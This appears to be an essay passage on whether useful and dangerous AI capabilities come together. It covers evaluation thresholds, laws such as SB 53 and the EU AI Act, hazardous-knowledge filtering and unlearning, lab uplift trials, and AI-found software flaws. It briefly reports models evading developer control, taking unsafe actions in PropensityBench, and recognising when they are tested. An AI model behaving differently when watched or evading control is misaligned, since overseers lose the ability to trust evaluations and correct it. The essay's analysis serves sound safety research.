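To make the tripwires' wording more exact, he paired them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the first tripwire, the AI might guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. For the second, he cited the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. In a modern version, people with some expertise would use an AI to attempt a safe task that normally requires a leading expert. For persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change more votes per dollar than advertising or canvassing does.

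Limit evals are expensive, so their main use is to guide the design of cheaper tests. If succeeding in the laboratory task requires knowing how to fix a failed experiment, testers can first ask the model about failed experiments. A model that can't answer would almost certainly fail the full task, though one that answers well might still be useless to an amateur in the lab. Even passing a limit eval wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous in the real world, but Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it is, because no better test would be available.

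Two of Karnofsky's comments bear directly on the dual-use claim. He thought an AI that finds software flaws might be at least as useful to defenders, who can repair them, as to attackers, so a high score on the tripwire might not mean much danger on balance. He also kept AI research on the list partly because an AI that could do it would probably be able to plan, recover from problems and coordinate over long projects, so the test would give warning of both the benefits and the risks of AI. This treats a general ability as a proxy for many dangerous ones, which is roughly the dual-use claim. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason for some caution about his view that companies should set their own thresholds before the science has settled.

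### How laws define dangerous AI

According to GovAI, the companies' policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws also have to cover companies that never wrote a policy, so they rely more on things a regulator can count.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It separately defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

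This wording has all the parts of a capability threshold, including a kind of baseline, because it excludes risks from information already public in a similar form. But the harm it requires is much smaller than in the companies' policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and notes that it isn't using any law's definition. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. The dual-use claim is easier to defend with California's meaning, because causing a smaller disaster takes less ability.

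The European Union's AI Act comes closer to assuming the claim. It classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's limit. A model can therefore fall into this category for being among the most capable overall, even if no one has shown that it can do anything dangerous.

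A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, although large enough, doesn't pose systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. In effect, the law starts from the dual-use claim and lets a developer try to prove an exception. A code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, names four specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow the code define their own levels of risk for each, largely in terms of what their models can do.

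Anthropic has proposed a law that combines the two approaches. It would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and identify very large developers by their revenue and spending. Its four dangers are nearly the same as the European ones, except that automated research replaces manipulation.

In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three of the proposals American lawmakers had put forward that year: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would require a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Much of the definition of danger would therefore depend on the evaluations. That is sensible while the science is changing, but it postpones the difficult work of defining danger, and nobody can say whether the bills assume the dual-use claim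 until somebody designs the tests.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits. Banning precursors makes sense only if the traits reliably lead to something dangerous and developers can't keep the useful ones without the rest. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, the bill treats abilities that useful models already have as signs of danger, which is a very strong form of the dual-use claim.

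At the other extreme, an executive order that month told American federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change AI's legal definition. But the order makes the term useless for sorting AI by danger, because a spam filter now has the same official name as a system that could outwit everyone on Earth. If Congress banned "superintelligence", people could easily misunderstand what the ban covered.

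### Which wordings testers could apply

The definitions that are easiest to apply tend to be the ones that treat general ability as a stand-in for danger.

| Wording | Could testers apply it to a model today? | Does general ability stand in for danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training computation | Yes, from the developer's records | Yes |
| "High-impact capabilities" in the EU's AI Act | Yes, by comparing it with other models | Yes, unless the developer proves an exception |
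| Help with known weapons | Mostly, using harmless substitute tasks | No |
| Replacing a specialist in novel weapons | Only roughly | No |
| Replacing a company's whole research staff | In principle, but a full trial could take months | Yes, within research |
| Doubling the rate of AI progress | No, because it describes a company over time | Yes, within research |
| "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 | Only in part, because it also depends on people and defences | No |

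Known-weapons thresholds are the best of these for examining the dual-use claim. They define a dangerous task without reference to the model's usefulness, and researchers can test whether people do better at that task with the model's help. If a transformative AI did not improve people's performance, even after serious effort to draw out its abilities, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for misuse of that kind.

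Compute thresholds can't provide such evidence, but they help regulators decide which models to inspect. A regulator can't run a laboratory trial on every model, and the largest ones are the most likely to have new abilities. It is a mistake, though, to treat a threshold as a finding that the models above it are dangerous and the ones below it are safe.

A fixed limit also becomes outdated. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a tenth of that in about two years. It would then be far below California's limit but still have the same abilities, including any dangerous ones. Meanwhile, larger models would keep crossing the limit whether or not they were dangerous.

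The European rule allows a very capable but harmless model to be exempted, and it is the only law that openly lets a developer try to disprove the dual-use claim. In practice that would be difficult because tests can't yet rule out dangerous abilities, so a developer with a real counterexample might be unable to convince a regulator.

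## From 2024: measurements of whether useful and dangerous abilities come together

Whether useful and dangerous abilities come together is partly a question of fact, and researchers have begun to test it. The simplest way is to test many models on both ordinary and hazardous subjects and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the other.

### Scores that rise together

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison incidentally in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many tests of AI safety mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let a company train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

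To check, they first gave each model a single score for general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as logic, common sense, medicine and mathematics, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights,

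capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the ranking of the models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

One of the safety tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what a weapon-maker or hacker would need. Ren and colleagues scored it so that a higher number meant a safer model, which made their correlations negative. Turned round to show hazardous knowledge, the figures are:

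| Hazardous subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Computer security | 86.0% | 85.7% |

These correlations are strong. Since the capability score captures 71% of the variation in the ordinary tests, its correlation with a typical ordinary test should be about √0.71, or 84%. That is a slightly different kind of correlation, so the comparison is rough. Hazardous knowledge therefore follows general capability about as closely as mathematics or common sense does.

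Part of this may be skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, when random guessing would score 25%. A more capable model might be better at using clues like this without knowing any more about viruses.

The pattern has continued in newer models. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and found that knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology rose within every family. Comparing a company's models with its earlier ones controls for some differences between companies. But later models usually have more computing power, more data and better training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these increased the hazardous knowledge.

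A model's tendency to act unsafely seems to be separate from its ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to take unsafe actions with their rating on a public leaderboard of general ability, and found little connection. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had one of the strongest unsafe tendencies, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but had a much weaker one. It is mildly encouraging that equally capable models can behave so differently, but this is not evidence against the dual-use claim, which is about ability.

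### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation among existing models doesn't show that one ability requires the other. Developers train nearly all large language models on a huge sample of the internet, which contains both harmless and hazardous chemistry, and a larger model learns more of both.

Ren and colleagues calculated their correlations for general language models. Their sample did not include AlphaFold or other narrow systems, which are among the best candidates for AI that is useful but not dangerous.

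A more basic problem is that a correlation compares how models rank, while the dual-use claim is about thresholds. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for usefulness, and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 for hazardous knowledge. The correlation is perfect wherever the thresholds are set. If the transformative task requires a usefulness score of 4 and the dangerous task requires a hazardous knowledge score of 60, the two best models are transformative but not dangerous, and the claim is false. If the dangerous task requires a score of 25 instead, both are also dangerous and the claim is true.

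None of the models in the 2024 study came close to doing a transformative task in any demanding sense, so we can't use their scores to locate either threshold. The results do support the more modest conclusion that current methods tend to produce both kinds of knowledge when nobody tries to separate them. Testing whether the two can be separated would require a deliberate attempt to do so.

### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

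O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from learning hazardous biology in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns), making it small by commercial standards.

For some of the models, they first filtered the training text. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the ones that looked harmless, which lowered the share removed in that stage to about 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power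 that training took.

When the filtered models had to judge each answer to a hazardous biology question separately, without seeing the alternatives, they did about as well as random guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues detected no overall loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

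So a model can learn law, history and physics without learning much hazardous biology. But the dual-use claim mostly concerns more closely related abilities, such as making vaccines and making pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues used questions from high-school and college courses to measure the harmless biology that a useful model should keep. They left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. Anyone who wants AI to develop vaccines will want it to know virology, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering can preserve the most useful biology.

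When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats, the removal lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. That is still only about 0.06% of the text from the original training, and they concede that it isn't much in absolute terms. They suggest that finding good hazardous text to train on may be the greater obstacle.

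The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason, so the filtered models could still use hazardous information if somebody gave it to them. They did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person can usually look up whatever a model can, so the model may add little. That is fair for a small model answering factual questions, but much less reassuring for an AI that can do research, because it could connect facts from many places or work out things nobody had taught it. Filtering might therefore work best on models too weak to be transformative.

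Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive language. Planning and persuasion are probably hard to filter out too. A model could learn about both from novels, history books and business news, and no short list of terms would catch all of that.

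### Taking it out afterwards

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer that already has a model can try machine unlearning, but this often damages legitimate knowledge in the same field. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) attributes the damage to overlap inside the model. Someone checking that a security fix works and someone trying to break into the same program use much the same vocabulary and reasoning, and the model handles their questions with many of the same parameters. Changing those parameters so that the model can't help the attacker also makes it worse at helping the defender.

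Ronchetti proposes a way to limit the damage. When a model processes a question, each of its layers receives a long list of numbers, *h*, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ronchetti takes legitimate questions that closely resemble hazardous ones and finds a small set of directions in that space that accounts for 95% of the activity they produce. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix *V*, all at right angles and of length 1. The method then allows only changes to the model of the form

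Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ),

where Δ*W* is whatever change would best remove the hazardous knowledge, and *I* is the matrix that leaves everything as it was. If the activity from a legitimate question lies entirely along the chosen directions, then *h* = *Vc* for some list of numbers *c*. Because *V*ᵀ*V* = *I*, the effect of the change on that question is

Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)*Vc* = Δ*W*(*Vc* − *Vc*) = 0.

The model therefore responds to the legitimate question as before, but its response to a hazardous question can change if that question also produces activity in other directions.

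Ronchetti found a lot of room for such changes. In the edited layers, the legitimate questions used only 8% of the dimensions on average. Even larger sets of questions and a 99% standard left between 27% and 73% of the dimensions free. If harmless and hazardous knowledge were completely entangled inside these models, there would be hardly any way to change one without the other.

The results on four open models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, were more mixed. One model's rate of harmful answers to the hazardous questions fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but another's fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both kept full accuracy on the matching legitimate questions. A quicker version of the method reduced one model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous computer-security knowledge from 38.4% to 31.5%, and another's from 41.1% to 39.1%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the two models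 lost roughly half and an eighth of their advantage over guessing, respectively. The method evidently protects useful knowledge better than it removes dangerous knowledge.

The protection also depends on which legitimate questions the developer thought to include, so a vaccine researcher who asks about something quite different has no guarantee of it. Ronchetti tested whether the models would relearn the hazardous material over only 100 training steps, compared with 10,000 for the filtered models. Ronchetti's models resisted for all 100 steps, whereas a standard method had lost half its effect after 30.

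### What separation would refute

If a developer used methods like these to build a transformative AI and showed that it contained no useful knowledge of biological weapons, the effect on the dual-use claim would depend on which version of the claim was meant.

| Version of the claim | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Every transformative AI can do every dangerous task | It would be false |
| Every transformative AI can do at least one dangerous task | It would survive if the AI could, for example, cause a catastrophic cyberattack |
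| The weak version, but only for AI that current methods produce | It would survive for the same reason, and also if developers could get such an AI only with a new method |
| Every transformative AI would help a person to do something catastrophic | It would survive if the AI was dangerous in another field, or if a user could supply the missing biology |
| Every transformative AI could cause a catastrophe by acting alone | It would survive if the AI could still plan, deceive people and break into computers |

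Removing one danger therefore refutes only the strongest version. To refute the weak version, a developer would have to remove every route to catastrophe from the same AI while keeping it transformative. If filtering out each field also removed a little useful knowledge, the losses could add up.

Nobody has built a transformative AI with even one danger removed in this way. The existing experiments refute the weaker claim that hazardous knowledge must increase along with everything else a model learns. They also suggest that partly separating useful abilities from dangerous ones is practical, at least for models that do routine work.

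### Novices at the laboratory bench

A model can know a lot about viruses without being much help in the lab. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties (METR, 2026), but it wasn't clear whether an untrained person could use that knowledge. Two studies published in February 2026 tested this with models from around the same time and got very different results.

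In one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on difficult biology problems entirely on a computer. Ten alternated between using several leading AI models and using only the internet, while the other 47 did one or the other. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

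Four of the tests also had scores from experts without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. This comparison may be a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. More surprisingly, models working alone often did better than novices using them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on one virology test experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%. Apparently the novices were asking poor questions or not making good use of the answers.

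The other study took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked.

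Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but even that difference was not quite statistically significant.

So few people finished that the main result is very imprecise. It is consistent with AI dividing the chance of success by four or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group had completed the step. AI seems to have helped people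 get further, though not usually to the end.

This is good evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models. The sixfold increase in the invented example used earlier to explain thresholds is well outside the range the trial supports, at least for novices doing this sort of work. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who would know when an answer was wrong and could already do the practical work.

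### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The participants' records suggest that the AI's shortcomings contributed to this result, along with a lack of tacit knowledge, which is how people often explain such results. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people get from experience and find hard to write down. If a lack of it were the whole explanation, better models might not make much difference.

In November 2026, RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a new analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. It examined a task in which participants had to choose the right components and a way to combine them before starting the practical work. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56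 had ordered several components that included the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt.

If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was about 41%, not 21%. The rate for the whole group might be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the choice required no manual skill, and the models had often given bad advice about it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

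According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but nobody will know how much more until someone runs the trial, and the models will probably have changed again by then.

In October 2026 another group at SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is an unreliable defence. They drew on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues. Their argument rests partly on expert judgement, but the trial offers it some support. Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, so inexperience stops most people but not everyone.

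A larger uplift would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

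The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reflects the same uncertainty. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. Those results do not show that the models would help. But reassuring results are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because models now more often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic has since gone further and judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 meets the known-weapons threshold.

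The laboratory trial suggests that both thresholds, T and D, were higher in 2025 than the models' test scores implied. Growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary steps in medical research, so a model that gave the novices little help would also have given little help to a beginner with good intentions. The trial therefore doesn't suggest a gap between T and D, and it isn't a counterexample to the dual-use claim.

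### Finding flaws in software

In computer security, an AI can examine a program, write an attack and test it entirely on a computer, so it doesn't need a person to do lab work.

Claude Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. It attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

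This is some of the best evidence for the dual-use claim from any real system, at least for AI that current methods produce. A company trying to make a model better at programming also made it better at hacking. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and programming and security are closely related, so it isn't surprising that the two skills improved together. It would be more surprising if a model got better at breaking into computers by practising an unrelated task such as translation.

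In October 2026, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and people worried that attackers using the same AI skill would be faster than the repairs. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites.

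Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. However, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks. This is encouraging for defenders, since AI helped people trying to repair PHP before it was known to have helped anyone attack it. But a report of a flaw is also useful to attackers, who need to find only one vulnerable website among the millions that defenders have to update.

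Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is harder to judge because the details are not public. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on the subject. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. In it, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings, that they were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

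Outsiders can't check that last statement without seeing the findings. But both companies consider the work sensitive enough to restrict, which is some evidence of a link between useful and dangerous research. Much of cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. AI that can settle famous conjectures might also solve some of these problems, so even an AI built only to write proofs could be dangerous.

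The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because others could make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). On this view, the useful and dangerous work are so close that defending against a weakness requires looking for it.

### Computer security compared with biology

The link between useful and dangerous abilities seems tighter in computer security than in biology. The correlations from 2024 don't explain this, because they were almost the same for both subjects: 86.0% for computer security and 87.5% for biology. The difference is that once a model has the knowledge, acting on a hazardous idea in biology still requires a laboratory, materials and somebody who can do the work, while in computer security it often requires only a few more lines of code.

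Breaking software is also easier for an AI to practice than biology. An AI can make thousands of attempts a day and see whether each one worked, which suits current training methods well. A biological experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons nobody understands.

A company can leave most of virology out of a general assistant and lose few customers, but programming is one of the main things people pay AI companies for. To write secure software, a model has to recognise insecure software, which is also an attacker's first step. Ronchetti reduced some hazardous security knowledge without harming the matching legitimate knowledge, so the two kinds of knowledge aren't identical. But the reductions on the multiple-choice test were modest, and the models were far less capable than Mythos.

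However, an ability can be closely linked to harm without being closely linked to catastrophe. Most software flaws let an attacker steal data or shut down a website, and the owners can usually repair them, but nobody can patch a virus that is already spreading between people. Computer security may therefore offer the clearest examples of an ability that is both useful and harmful, while biology has the more obvious route to catastrophe. How far this is true depends on how many important systems share the same weakness and how quickly people can fix it. If the cryptography that banks, hospitals and armies all rely on had a weakness, replacing it could take years.
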